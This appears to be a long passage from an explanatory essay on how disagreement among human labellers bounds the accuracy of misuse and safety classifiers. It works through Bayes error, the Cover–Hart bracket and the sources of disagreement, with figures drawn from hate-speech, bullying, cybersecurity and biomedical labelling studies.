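In a second experiment, Richie and colleagues made the annotators more consistent, gave them different thresholds, hid from the model a variable the annotators used, and in some runs made the model's decisions partly random. Different thresholds lowered agreement but widened the model's lead, because the model learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than they were to each other. The model also led in a fairly realistic case, where the kappa between annotators was 0.61, their thresholds differed slightly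 and the hidden variable was of minor importance.

Agreement exceeded the model's score in only 8 of the 54 combinations. In all eight, the annotators used the hidden variable, and in seven the model's decisions were also partly random. A guard model that reads one message while labellers see the whole conversation is in a similar position, so it may well score below their agreement. Better inputs could then raise its score even though the labellers still disagree as much.

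Agreement and model performance were correlated in the first experiment (r = 0.48), and Richie and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why people believe in the ceiling. The belief can lead researchers to abandon a test set too early. Richie and colleagues give the example of researchers who built a new word-similarity dataset after automatic methods had reached human agreement on the older ones, even though the older datasets might still have been useful for improving those methods.

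### Accuracy against labels nobody has observed

So far, we have counted a prediction as correct if it matches a labeller's label. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2023) instead assumes that every item has a true label that nobody has observed, and proves two inequalities about accuracy measured against that label.

Agreement among labellers limits their own average accuracy, which is at most the square root of their average pairwise agreement, counting each labeller's perfect agreement with themselves. The proof assumes that a labeller is at least as likely to be right when another labeller is right as in general. Two labellers are then both right, and so agree, at least as often as the product of their accuracies. If many labellers agree with one another 81% of the time, their average accuracy is at most about 90%. For a team of three with the same agreement,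 the limit is 93.5%, because self-agreement makes up more of the average.

The other inequality is that the classifier's accuracy against the true label is at least as high as its agreement with the reference label. This assumes that, on items where the reference label is wrong, the classifier is at least as likely to give the true label as any particular wrong one. Errors in the reference labels then remove at least as many matches as they add.

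The first inequality gives an upper bound on labellers' accuracy, and a classifier that agrees with the reference labels more often than this bound is more accurate than the average labeller. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Xu and colleagues put the bound at 90.4%, and the best model matched the reference labels on 91.9% of items. On a five-way sentiment task, they found no model that exceeded the bound. The best model scored 59.1%, below even the tighter, approximate bound of 66.0%.

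Xu and colleagues checked the assumptions on images with known answers, asking ten people to name the most common colour or shape. For shapes, a labeller was right 54% of the time overall and 59% of the time when another labeller was right. On the images where most labellers were wrong, a weak model gave the true shape 58% of the time and a stronger one 90%.

The assumption about the classifier is harder to accept for misuse. With only two labels, it means the classifier must be right on at least half of the items where the reference label is wrong. A guard model trained on labels from the same process will probably learn some of the same systematic mistakes. If labellers mark every mention of exploit code as harmful, the model can learn to do the same and agree with them when they wrongly mark harmless security lessons. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman,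 2009) discusses Reidsma and Carletta's finding that when a classifier and a labeller overuse the same category, scores against that person's labels are often too high. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting some true labels where possible to check the assumptions. For the vulnerability scan, that would mean finding out who had sent the request.

### What disagreement tells us about the limit

Although agreement is not the ceiling, it narrows down where the ceiling is. Let D be the pairwise disagreement rate, meaning how often two labellers give the same item different labels. Assume that the pool is exchangeable, in the sense that every label on an item is an independent draw with the same probability η of being "harmful". Two labellers then disagree on that item with probability 2η(1 − η). Writing A for min(η, 1 − η), the Bayes error and the disagreement rate are:

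Err* = E[A]

D = E[2η(1 − η)] = E[2A(1 − A)]

Since A is never more than ½, 2(1 − A) is at least 1, so D ≥ E[A] = Err*. For the other side, expand D as 2E[A] − 2E[A²]. The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so D ≤ 2Err*(1 − Err*). Solving this for Err* gives the lower end of the bracket:

(1 − √(1 − 2D)) / 2 ≤ Err* ≤ D

This is the Cover–Hart inequality, which Cover and Hart derived in 1967 for a classifier that copies the label of the most similar item in its training data. With enough data, that item has almost the same soft label as the new one, so copying its label is like asking a second labeller. Devroye's *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (1981) gives a short proof that needs no conditions on the distribution of items.

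If labellers disagree on 15% of pairs, the Bayes error is between 8.2% and 15%, so the best classifier can match a randomly drawn labeller on between 85% and 91.8% of items. The labellers' 85% agreement rate is therefore a lower limit on the best classifier's performance, although it is commonly claimed to be the upper limit.

The disagreement rate alone doesn't determine where the Bayes error falls within this range. The Bayes error is 15% if labellers split evenly on 30% of the items and agree completely on the rest. It is 8.2% if, on every item, 8.2% of labellers disagree with the others, which might happen if they all made occasional slips. The gap widens when the label is the majority vote of five labellers. The Bayes error stays at 15% in the first case but falls to about 0.5% in the second, because at least three of the five would have to slip on the same item.

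Beigman Klebanov and Beigman model labelling as a mix of easy items, on which everyone agrees, and hard items, on which each labeller flips a coin. In their example, two people agree on 900 of 1,000 items, with both labels equally common and a kappa of 0.8. The 100 disagreements imply about 200 hard items, because two coin flips match half the time. Removing the disagreements would leave a test set of 900 items, about 100 of them hard, so about 11% of the labels would still be coin flips.

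The bracket on Err* also limits F1. The earlier bound, 2θ / (2θ + Err*), is highest when Err* is as small as the bracket allows. With 15% disagreement, the best F1 is therefore at most 0.92 on a set where 46% of items are harmful, and at most 0.76 where 13% are. These figures assume that each reference label comes from a single labeller, and using a vote among several labellers could raise both.

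Researchers now often compare agreement rates to check whether an AI model can replace human labellers. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compares two model judges with three people on 80 examples, and finds that the judges agree with the people at least as well as the people agree with each other. Agreement between people is not a ceiling here, because a consistent judge should be able to exceed it. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which evaluates undesirable behaviour in AI responses, the judge matched people 86.7% of the time and people matched each other 88.9% of the time. The paper reasonably concludes that the judge is about as consistent with people as they are with one another. But 11.1% disagreement between people would allow a judge to match them up to 94.1% of the time, so a judge on a par with another person may still have room to improve. These figures are rough because they rest on only 90 comparisons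 between people.

Some label schemes have more than two categories, such as Qwen3Guard's safe, controversial and unsafe. *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (2020) gives the Cover–Hart bound for C categories, whose lower end is D / (1 + √(1 − C·D/(C − 1))). For three categories and 15% disagreement, the lower end is 8.0%.

### When the bracket fails

The bracket can be wrong if labellers influence one another. Suppose independent labellers would disagree on 15% of items, but half of the second labels are copied from the first. Measured disagreement falls to 7.5%, and the bracket becomes 3.9% to 7.5%. The true Bayes error is at least 8.2%, so the whole bracket is too low. Showing every labeller the same model suggestion can have a similar effect. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated benchmarks, avoids this by calculating agreement from the labels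 its annotators gave before a model-assisted review.

Small fixed teams can cause the opposite error. Suppose two labellers have different policies and always disagree on the same 20% of items. If one of them, chosen at random, supplies each reference label, those items have a soft label of 0.5 and the Bayes error over the whole set is 10%. The bracket calculated from 20% disagreement runs from 11.3% to 20%, which excludes the true value. The formula should use a disagreement rate of 10%, because two independent draws from this two-person pool would pick the same person half the time.

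The people who supply the reference labels must also come from the pool whose disagreement was measured. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) had several teams look for arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 across teams using the same guidelines, and the paper attributes most of this variation to who was on each team. A bracket calculated from the team that agreed most would give a misleadingly low limit for another team's labels.

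Chance-corrected agreement figures such as kappa must first be converted to a disagreement rate, D. For two labellers, D = (1 − κ)(1 − chance agreement), and chance agreement depends on how common each label is. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 for whether prompts are harmful. If half of the labels were "harmful", D would be 22.5% and the Bayes error would be between 12.9% and 22.5%. If only 10% were, D would be 8.1% and the Bayes error would be between 4.2% and 8.1%. Either range would apply only to borderline prompts like those in the study, which came from a strong guard model's mistakes.

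In *Gold vs. Translation*, three annotators per language sorted benchmark questions into two classes, one much more common than the other. Pairs of annotators agreed 89% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.25. If the annotators were exchangeable, the 11% disagreement puts the Bayes error between 5.8% and 11%. Mistaking the kappa of 0.25 for a raw agreement rate would imply 75% disagreement, which is impossible because disagreement between exchangeable annotators can't exceed 50% when there are two labels.

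## Which disagreement is irreducible, and relative to what

The Bayes error limits how well a classifier can predict labels, but developers mostly want to know how well it can detect dangerous outputs. To get from one to the other, someone would have to argue roughly as follows:

1. Labellers split on some items.
2. The split is a property of the item and does not come from careless labelling.
3. No further information would settle it.
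4. The label records what the classifier should detect.
5. Therefore, no classifier can detect dangerous outputs better than the Bayes error allows.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, cites a study that found plausible label variation in at least 20% of its data, even though labellers only had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The other premises depend on why labellers disagree.

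### Five sources of disagreement

| Source | Misuse example | What would shrink it |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | A tired labeller marks working malware as harmless | Repeat labelling |
| Vague guideline | The rule forbids "help with hacking", and an output explains a published software flaw | A sharper rule |
| Missing context | Either the code's owner or an intruder could have asked for a vulnerability scan | Information about who is asking, and why |
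| Missing expertise | A labeller can't tell whether a chemical procedure would work | Expert labellers |
| Conflict of values | A guide to avoiding surveillance would help both dissidents and criminals | Nothing, short of picking a side |

Several of these can affect the same output. With the vulnerability scan, one labeller may misread the code, another may not know how easy the flaws are to exploit, and two more may picture different senders.

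In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects. They similarly distinguish errors, ambiguous instructions, items that contain too little information, subjectivity, and labellers from outside the intended population. Missing expertise fits best in the last category, since a developer who wants chemists' judgements may have hired people who know no chemistry.

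### Slips

Premise 2 would fail if most disagreements between labellers were slips or misunderstandings, as may be the case in some language tasks. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) reports figures for two collections of texts in which people marked what pronouns and similar phrases refer to. In Phrase Detectives, labellers disagreed on 64.3% of items, but ambiguity explained only 12.6% of those disagreements. In OntoNotes, ambiguity explained 31% of disagreements.

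Disagreement over harmful content probably comes mainly from subjectivity. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, cites a study of offensive language in which subjectivity was the main source. Counting every item with any disagreement exaggerates the problem when many people label each item. If 20 people label an item and each independently mislabels 2% of the time, about a third of unambiguous items will have at least one dissenting label.

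Asking the same person twice helps separate slips from settled views. Suppose 60% of labels on the scan output say "harmful". This could happen because 60% of labellers firmly believe it is harmful and the rest firmly believe it isn't. Or every labeller might waver and answer "harmful" 60% of the time. In both cases, two different people would agree 52% of the time, and the Bayes error for a single label would be 40%. But labellers with firm views would always repeat their answer, while those who waver would repeat it only 52% of the time.

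Few researchers check whether labellers give the same answers when they label the same items twice. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported this check. Nobody has settled how long to wait between the two rounds, and the results can mislead. A labeller may change a label because the output is hard to judge, or may repeat a label after misreading the output the same way both times.

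Treating every disagreement as a mistake can also be unfair to labellers. Harvey and colleagues describe a study in which managers responded to low agreement by rejecting many people's work and not paying them, although unclear instructions or items were a more likely cause of such widespread disagreement.

### What a sharper rule changes

Disagreement that remains after careful relabelling is still not a property of the item alone. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021), a paper on writing guidelines for crowdworkers, describes ambiguity as an interaction between the item and the guideline.

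An experiment on hate speech shows how much the guideline can matter. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Implied Bayes error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 | 15.4–26.1% |
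| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 | 16.5–27.5% |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 | 3.2–6.3% |

The ranges for the Bayes error come from the Cover–Hart inequality and assume that each reference label comes from one more person in the same population, given the same instructions. Detailed guidelines cut the Bayes error by more than half, from at least 15.4% to at most 6.3%, while a short definition made no real difference to agreement. Since the posts were the same, premise 2 is wrong as stated. The split in labels depends on the item, the rule and the people who apply it.

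Röttger and colleagues point out that whoever writes detailed guidelines has to choose "which one belief to encode", and the labellers then apply it. The people with detailed guidelines therefore didn't discover more about which posts were hateful. Röttger and colleagues recommend such guidelines when a company needs a model to enforce its content policy, and asking for labellers' own views when the aim is to study those views.

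The same goes for misuse. If labellers split on whether explaining a published flaw counts as "help with hacking", a developer can end most of the disagreement by ruling that only working exploit code counts, but nobody will have learned whether the explanation helps attackers. In the extreme case, a developer could label every output that contains the word "exploit" as harmful, which would reduce the Bayes error to zero but make the labels nearly useless.

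Anthropic made a decision of this kind for chemical weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on examples generated from written rules that list both harmful and harmless content. The harmless list includes very basic or vague information about chemical weapons, which labellers might well have disagreed about without that rule.

It is often hard to tell whether a clarification settles a question of wording or of values. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* gives the example of a ban on "offensive language" that leaves unclear whether a teacher may quote it, and notes that clarifying a policy often means making a normative choice. Harvey and colleagues suggest better instructions and better categories as remedies for both ambiguity and subjectivity.

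But some sharper rules can make labels reflect the danger more accurately, as well as settle which side of a disagreement to take. For example, the scale that Linder and colleagues used rates contribution to an attack, which an expert can check.

### Context, and who gets to see it

Premise 3 fails whenever a missing fact would settle the disagreement. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a slur that its targets have reclaimed. Whether a post containing the slur is hate speech depends on who wrote the post, which may not be clear from the text.

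Extra context lowers the Bayes error if the classifier sees it too. For a fixed set of labels, more input can never raise the error, because a classifier can always ignore the extra input. But the error can rise if only the labellers get the context. Suppose 60% of labellers who see only the text of a scan output call it harmful, so the Bayes error on such outputs is 40%. The developer then shows labellers the account's history, and they call 95% of intruders' scans and 5% of owners' scans harmful.

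| What the classifier sees | Share of scans from intruders | Bayes error on scans |
|---|---|---|
| Text and account history | Any | 5% |
| Text only | 10% | 14% |
| Text only | 50% | 50% |

If half of the scans come from intruders, the labellers now agree almost perfectly, but a classifier that reads only the text can do no better than a coin flip. Its lowest possible error rate has risen from 40% to 50%, even though the labels have improved. A low disagreement rate among well-informed labellers in an evaluation may therefore be a poor guide to what a less informed classifier could achieve.

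Anthropic's later classifiers offer some evidence that context helps in practice. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared an older design, in which one classifier reads the prompt and another reads only the answer, with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. When both were calibrated to refuse 0.1% of a public set of chat conversations, the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic and the newer one 0.038%. Context may not explain the whole difference, because the newer design also used a larger model to judge answers, and the two systems guarded different versions of Claude.

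### Missing expertise

Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical-weapons classifiers on ordinary chemistry questions from two public exams for language models. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, a graduate-level science test.

Larger classifiers generally flagged fewer questions from both exams, so the higher figure doesn't show that advanced chemistry is too close to weapons chemistry for anyone to separate the two. The classifiers' resistance to attacks was held constant in this comparison, so the larger ones weren't just letting more harmful requests through. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the high rate mainly reflects a "capability limitation". An estimate of the Bayes error based on the smaller classifiers' mistakes would have been too high, because the apparent ambiguity was at least partly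 due to those classifiers' lack of competence.

Sharma and colleagues counted every flag on these questions as a mistake because the questions came from exams. No panel of labellers split on them. The result therefore shows how missing knowledge can look like ambiguity, but not how often chemists would disagree about outputs close to the line the rules draw.

The effect is smaller on questions from real users. Of 1,000 chemistry-related queries, the main model refused 3.6% by itself, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. In a sample of 5,000 general conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

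By December 2025 the successor system was flagging 0.05% of production traffic. The improvement may not come entirely from more capable classifiers, because the newer system also enforces different rules and protects a different model. Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073% for their own version of the older design, so most of the drop from 0.38% isn't due to the new design. They compare the systems on production traffic, not exam questions, so we don't know how far the 26% has fallen. Consistent with the earlier pattern, they found that a low-compute detector that uses the main model's internal activity flagged benign science requests more often than separately trained classifiers did.

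Experts can remove the disagreement that comes from not knowing the facts, but they don't always agree on the rest. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) reports low to moderate agreement among experts who rated arguments with a scheme they had developed themselves. Rating arguments requires more judgement than checking whether a chemical procedure works, so experts on weapons may agree more, though they would still have to decide how much help is too much.

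Adding experts can increase disagreement. If no labeller recognises an attack technique, they may all call the output harmless, and the Bayes error on it is zero. If specialists who do recognise the technique replace half of them, the soft label rises to 0.5 and the Bayes error rises to 50%, its maximum, even though the labellers as a group know more than before.

### Conflicts of value

Two labellers may still disagree about the guide to avoiding surveillance even if they know who is asking for it, understand how well it works and have read the same rule. If one cares more about protecting dissidents and the other about catching criminals, more facts would not resolve their disagreement.

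In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) contrasts two disputes about a picture. Evidence can settle whether the artist painted it in oils, because people who argue over that agree on what the words mean. People who argue over whether it is a work of art disagree about how the term should be used. Gallie held that no argument can resolve such disputes, although both sides can have good reasons and evidence.

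Gallie's main example is an imaginary championship in a game like skittles, with no scores and no judges. Each team's supporters call it the champion because they value speed, direction or spin differently. "Hateful" may work in a similar way, since labellers can give different weight to a speaker's intent, the words themselves and the effect on the target. The comparison is inexact because Gallie was writing about valued achievements such as art and democracy.

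Gallie also considered the objection that people in such disputes are merely using one word for two things. He replied that they are contesting a single concept if their different uses all derive from an example that everyone accepts. A developer can check for simple confusion by splitting the question, for example by asking labellers separately whether a joke insults a group and whether it encourages violence. If they agree on both answers and that ends the dispute, they had been answering different questions. If they still argue about which of the two makes a joke hateful, the disagreement is closer to the kind Gallie had in mind.

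Courts face similar disputes but have to decide them. In *Garner v Burr*, an English case reported in 1951, a man had fitted iron wheels to his chicken coop and towed it down a road behind a tractor. The law required "vehicles" to have pneumatic tyres. Magistrates acquitted him, and an appeal court reversed the decision on the same facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* suggests that the courts differed over how to balance reading criminal laws narrowly against serving Parliament's purpose of protecting the roads. The appeal court's ruling makes later decisions easier to predict, much as an adjudicated example does for labellers.

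The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the term "open texture" for the way rules leave some cases unsettled. Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "open texture" of language*, reads this mainly as a policy argument for applying rules with room for discretion, rather than as a claim that language is too imprecise to settle every case. For a misuse classifier, some disagreement would then come with having a rule that can cope with attacks its writers did not foresee. A developer could remove that disagreement by adopting a rigid rule, but might be worse off.

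Plank objects to the word "disagreement" because it implies that the different views can't all be right. Her alternative, "human label variation", covers cases where more than one label is plausible and excludes errors such as lapses of attention. If "Is this comment toxic?" has no single correct answer, a soft label of 0.6 fully describes how people judge the comment, and a classifier that outputs 0.6 has made no error. The Bayes error of 40% arises only because the evaluation requires both the classifier and the labeller to answer yes or no. *Position* (2026) takes a broader view and treats every ground truth as a human construction.

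Some disagreements that look like conflicts of value are partly factual. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which non-Black labellers were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Some of these labellers may not have known how its speakers use certain words, and might have changed their labels if someone had explained. It would be wrong to treat such labels as one more valid perspective without first checking whether the labellers understood the words.

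The statistical framework in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) can represent either one truth that all labellers share or a separate truth for each, and it includes a diagnostic for which of these better fits a given task. Choosing between them task by task seems more sensible than adopting one view for all harmful content, which ranges from tasteless jokes to weapons instructions.

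When labellers' values really conflict, a developer can reduce the measured disagreement only by deciding the question or by changing who labels. Rao and colleagues partly changed who labelled by using a screening task, which may have removed careless labellers but could also have removed careful ones with different values.

### Predicting the label and detecting the danger

Premise 4 is most plausible when the developer wants to reproduce labellers' judgements, as a company might to remove jokes its users find hateful. In that case, there may be no fact beyond those judgements for a classifier to get right. The premise is much less plausible for outputs that could help someone cause mass harm. Whether exploit code runs or a chemical procedure works doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so a classifier with enough information can be right even when labellers disagree.

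In the earlier set of 1,000 outputs, 900 are clearly harmless, 50 are clearly harmful, and labellers split evenly on the other 50. Suppose the labels on the clear cases are correct and 10 of the contested outputs would really help an attacker. The labels on the contested outputs are random, so they don't indicate which ones are dangerous. One classifier flags only the 60 dangerous outputs, while another flags every clearly harmful or contested output to get the best possible F1 against the labels.

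| | Flags the 60 dangerous outputs | Flags all 100 clear or contested outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against labels | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Precision against labels | 0.917 | 0.75 |
| Recall against labels | 0.733 | 1.00 |
| F1 against labels | 0.815 | 0.857 |
| Mistakes about danger | 0 | 40 |

The classifier that makes no mistakes about danger has the lower F1, so a developer who chose by F1 would pick the other one, which has 40 false alarms. The first classifier's accuracy already equals the maximum that the Bayes error allows, and more information about chemistry or computing could not raise it.

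This example makes danger look more clear-cut than it is. An output can make an attack slightly easier without making it likely, and somebody has to decide how much help is too much. Facts alone can't settle that, but they can show how much help an output gives, which a more knowledgeable classifier could judge better than the labellers.

Without premise 4, the argument supports only the narrower conclusion that no classifier can be expected to match the labels from a given process with an error rate below the Bayes error for the information it sees. Detecting danger has its own Bayes error, which depends on the probability that an output is dangerous, given what the classifier sees, rather than on the soft label. The two limits are the same if that probability equals the soft label for every output. For example, in every group of outputs that look identical to the classifier and have a soft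 label of 0.6, 60% would have to be dangerous.

There is little reason to expect this of vulnerability scans. Labellers might split 60 to 40 because they picture different senders, even if only one request in 100 comes from an intruder. If a classifier can't tell the senders apart, the Bayes error is 40% for predicting the label and 1% for predicting whether the sender is an intruder. But a classifier reaches that 1% by passing every scan, so it catches no intruders. If the labellers had all called the scans harmless, the Bayes error for the label would be zero, and the same classifier would score perfectly against those labels.

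## How much labellers disagree, by type of harm

Researchers have measured labeller disagreement on content ranging from Instagram insults to instructions for exploiting software flaws. Crowd workers often disagree when grading insults, while annotators grading biomedical answers rarely do. Much of this difference comes from the questions the labellers were asked and the items they were shown, so it is weaker evidence about the harms themselves than it seems.

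### Hate speech and bullying

In HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports that the workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In the test set, they disagreed on 67.9% of offensive posts, 50.5% of hateful posts and 35.5% of normal posts. On 405 of the 950 disputed test posts, the workers disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive.

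Misreading probably doesn't explain most of these 405 splits. Workers highlighted the words that justified their label, so Muhumuza and colleagues could check whether people who disagreed had noticed different things. They measured overlap as the number of words both workers highlighted divided by the number that at least one of them highlighted. Among pairs who chose different labels, 73.1% had an overlap of at least 0.3, 58.2% had more than 0.5, and some highlighted exactly the same words. Pairs who chose the same label overlapped no more, on average, than pairs who disagreed.

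These workers most likely saw the same insult but applied different thresholds. But an overlap of 0.3 is a loose standard, and a worker can highlight the right words and still pick a label carelessly. Muhumuza and colleagues accept that three labels per post are too few to distinguish different thresholds from noise.

They then trained BERT, an older language model, in three ways: on majority labels, on vote shares, and on each worker's own labels, averaging the resulting predictions. The table gives accuracy against the majority label.

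| Trained on | Unanimous posts | Disputed posts | Disputed between hateful and offensive only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 59.5% |
| Shares of votes | 80.2% | 57.7% | 60.5% |
| Each worker's labels | 82.6% | 54.5% | 55.3% |

None of the methods closed the gap, and Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the remedy has to come from how people label the posts. However, sorting posts by their votes creates part of the gap. Suppose every post were equally contested, with a soft label of 0.6, and a classifier flagged them all. It would match the majority label on 77% of the posts where three labellers agreed, but on only 60% of the posts where they split.

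Even the best possible classifier would score only 60% on those split votes, but a weak one could score the same. These models missed about a fifth of the labels even on unanimous posts, so they were probably well short of the limit.

Muhumuza and colleagues suggest replacing the choice between "hateful" and "offensive" with a graded scale of harm, which they expect to reduce disagreement. A study of bullying, *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026), gives some reason to doubt this. It used 106,618 Instagram comments, each graded by five crowd workers as not cyberbullying, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers selected 9,553 comments that at least three workers considered bullying and for which one severity level had the most votes. All five workers chose the same level for only 4.1% of them. The published vote patterns imply that two workers grading the same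 comment chose the same level just 38–40% of the time.

The workers had a rubric, so Bisharat and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to the subjectivity of the task. But the rubric gave only one example comment for each severity level, and more detailed guidance might have reduced the disagreement. The selection also left out 1,757 bullying comments on which no level had the most votes, so these figures understate disagreement over bullying as a whole.

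Bisharat and colleagues called a comment contested if no level received at least four of the five votes. The error rate on contested comments was 1.9 times the rate on clear ones. Contested comments accounted for about 85% of all errors, but they also made up 74% of the comments. Bisharat and colleagues note that the link between disagreement and errors is partly mechanical, since the majority label changes more easily when votes are split.

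Looking for comments that the bullying models were unsure about would barely help a developer find the contested ones. A model's uncertainty identified contested comments with an AUC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance.

### General safety labels

Companies and agencies often want a classifier to give a single verdict of safe or unsafe. In *LionGuard*, Foo and Khoo (2024) collected such verdicts for a moderation classifier aimed at Singlish, the English creole spoken in Singapore. Ninety-five crowd workers labelled 11,997 forum comments, three per comment. All three agreed on whether a comment was safe 52.9% of the time, despite extensive instructions.

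Three people are less likely to all agree than two. When three people split on a yes-or-no question, two of the three pairs disagree. Ignoring "I don't know" answers, the three workers split on 47.1% of comments, so pairs of workers disagreed in about 31% of cases. By the Cover–Hart bracket, the Bayes error for one worker's label would be between 19.5% and 31.4%.

Agreement varied widely by category:

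| Category | All three workers agreed |
|---|---|
| Toxic | 67.3% |
| Hateful | 70.6% |
| Harassment | 82.0% |
| Encouraging public harm | 87.9% |
| Violent | 94.3% |
| Sexual | 94.6% |
| Encouraging self-harm | 95.5% |

High raw agreement on self-harm is to be expected because such comments are rare, so it doesn't show that the category is the easiest to recognise. The language models that labelled the full dataset found only 82 self-harm comments among 138,000, or 0.06%. The workers still split 4.5% of the time, so comments on which they disagreed about self-harm probably far outnumbered those that all three placed in the category.

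This could make self-harm one of the hardest categories for a classifier to score well on. If nearly all split votes were one "yes" against two "noes", and hardly any comment got three "yes" votes, about 1.5% of individual labels would be "yes". The Bayes error would then be at least 1.5%, and no classifier could exceed an F1 of about 0.66 against a single worker's label.

Foo and Khoo report that the models' safe-or-unsafe labels matched the workers' labels on 94.1% of the comments where the workers all agreed among themselves and the models all agreed among themselves. These were 3,332 of the 11,997 comments (28%). The figure therefore doesn't measure how the models handle disputed comments.

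*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* found that models also disagree about safety. Its five labellers, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three small Qwen models, conflicted on 10–20% of the BeaverTails items about drugs, weapons and banned substances. The paper argues that people would probably disagree more, and that 3,000–6,000 labels could change if different people relabelled the dataset. This estimate extends a result for models in that one category to people in all categories. BeaverTails also lacks detailed guidelines, so each model applied its own interpretation of "unsafe", and a written policy might have reduced their disagreement.

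Most of these datasets have too few labels per item to show how much labellers disagree about each one. If 20% of labellers would call a comment harmful (a soft label of 0.2), a group of three will still vote unanimously 52% of the time. In DICES-350, a dataset of 350 conversations with a language model, 123 people rated each conversation, which is enough to estimate a soft label near 0.5 with a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points.

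A precise soft label can still mix answers to different questions. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* fitted a simple, readable model to each person's ratings and found that some raters had judged the whole conversation, including what the user wrote, when they were supposed to judge only whether the AI's response was safe. Others objected when the AI changed the subject without correcting the user, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The first group misunderstood the task, but the instructions did not settle whether the other two were right. Adding more raters would measure the split more precisely but would not separate these groups.

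### Malicious code and cyberattacks

Disagreement is also common among experts on technical misuse. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) asked three security experts to rate 430 known software vulnerabilities. For each one, the experts had to imagine a minimal proof of concept, which demonstrates that the flaw is real, and judge how easily someone could turn that demonstration into an attack. They were told to ignore any stated purpose, such as research. At level 1, the demonstration shows only that the flaw exists, and an attack would need major new work. At level 4, the demonstration already does damage or would need only a trivial change to do so, such as a different file name.

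Pairs of experts chose the same level 52.5% of the time. The quadratic-weighted kappa, averaged over the three pairs, was 0.65. On a four-level scale, quadratic weights count a disagreement between neighbouring levels as one-ninth of a disagreement between the highest and lowest levels. With linear weights, which count it as one-third, the same ratings had a kappa of 0.52.

A classifier usually only has to separate what to allow from what to block. Saebo and colleagues put the dividing line between levels 2 and 3, and two experts' ratings fell on the same side 82.4% of the time. If a similar expert supplied each reference label, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve (the Bayes error) would be between 9.8% and 17.6%. The measured disagreement may be slightly too low, because experts could ask to see a language model's rating before giving their own.

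The published rates imply that in 219 of the 1,242 pairs of ratings, the two experts disagreed over what is risky. In 164 of these, their ratings were at least two levels apart. For example, one expert might have thought that an attack would need major new research, while the other thought that the demonstration was already a dangerous tool. Dropping borderline cases between levels 2 and 3 would therefore remove only about a quarter of the disagreements.

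Saebo and colleagues also tested whether the combined ratings reflect more than the experts' opinions. They asked two AI models to build working exploits, with and without a proof of concept to start from. For the 27 vulnerabilities rated level 4, the proof of concept raised the number of successes from 15 to 26 for the first model and from 21 to 26 for the second. For the 24 rated level 3, successes rose from 14 to 17 and from 11 to 18, respectively. The combined ratings therefore seem to track how much a proof of concept helps an attacker, even though any single expert's rating is unreliable.

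Agreement was much higher when labellers only had to say what kind of output a request called for. Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, had five language models sort 3,133 prompts from four public test sets into requests for working code and requests for knowledge. All five gave the same answer on 69.3% of prompts, counting a prompt as not unanimous if any model failed to give a usable answer. Among the 2,488 prompts with five usable answers, 87.2% were unanimous, and pairs of models disagreed on about 6% on average.

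The models did not judge how harmful a request was. The instructions class a request for a detailed terrorist attack plan as "knowledge" and a request for a simple keylogger, a program that records what someone types, as "code". A unanimous vote is therefore little help in deciding which prompts a misuse classifier should flag.

Young and Moody tried adding two categories, "mixed" and "unclear". Agreement fell, mostly because the models labelled different prompts as "mixed", so Young and Moody dropped both categories. That choice suits their purpose, but some of the high agreement comes from removing the labels for doubtful cases.

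### Biology and chemistry: clear harm or a tight rubric?

Studies of scientific misuse report the highest agreement between labellers. In *BioDisclose*, Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026) had two annotators grade 250 answers to requests for restricted biomedical information as refusal, general concepts, partial technical details, or a complete procedure. The annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.93, which implies that they disagreed on at most about 5% of answers.

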